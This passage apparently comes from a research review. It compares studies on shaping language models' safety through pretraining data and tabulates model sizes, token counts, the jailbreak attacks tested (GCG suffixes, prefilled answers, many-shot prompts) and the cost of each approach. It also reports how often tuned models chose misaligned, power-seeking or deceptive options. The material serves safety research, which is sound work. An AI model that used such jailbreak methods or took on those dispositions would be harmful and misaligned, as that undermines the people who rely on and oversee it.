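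A model can therefore inherit dispositions from pretraining that ordinary tuning doesn't erase. But Tice and colleagues' main tests measure which option a model picks when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Their tuning data mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous help, while their questions tested for power-seeking and deception. Tuning that addressed those behaviours might have narrowed the gap. The questions also addressed the model as an AI assistant, whereas a role-play jailbreak moves it away from that character. Better examples of how an assistant behaves would help against such jailbreaks only if they also made the model less likely to leave that character, as activation capping does by limiting its activations as it runs.

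*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that writing the desired character into the pretraining text does make models more robust to jailbreaks.

### Scale, cost and the attacks tested

The studies differ so much in what they tested that their headline figures can't be ranked.

| Study | Largest model | Pretraining tokens | Jailbreak prompts tried on tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | 600 billion | None in the main tests |
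| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | GCG |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 billion in the main tests | GCG and prefilled answers |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | None on their own models, which had no tuning |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 to 26 billion | GCG, with steering in place of tuning |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | None in the main tests |

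These tests rarely include role-play and many-shot prompts, although those are the attacks most likely to exploit abilities learned in pretraining. Only O'Brien and colleagues tested prompts with examples, using the two models from Maini and colleagues' project, and they found that filtering made the models more vulnerable. The experiments therefore provide evidence mainly about suffixes and prefilled answers, and the thin protection that tuning adds already explains much of the weakness to those attacks.

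The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and it is unclear whether the benefits would grow or shrink with size. Li, Tang and colleagues found that models with reflections only in tuning improved quickly at recognising unsafe text as they got larger, but remained worse at it than models that saw reflections in pretraining. A large model may need less help from pretraining because it learns more from each tuning example.

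Preparing the data takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. Li, Tang and colleagues' system took about 3,200 GPU hours to label 100 billion tokens, and would take 320,000 hours for 10 trillion tokens if the time grew in proportion. Most of the computation goes into repeating the pretraining, which took about 20,000 GPU hours for each of Tice and colleagues' models. They didn't have the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they don't know how much their results vary by chance. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

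Developers may not have to retrain a model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the tuned model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* similarly reports that midtraining is enough to make models robust to typical jailbreaks, although on harder tests, starting from the first token had an advantage that grew with the amount of pretraining.
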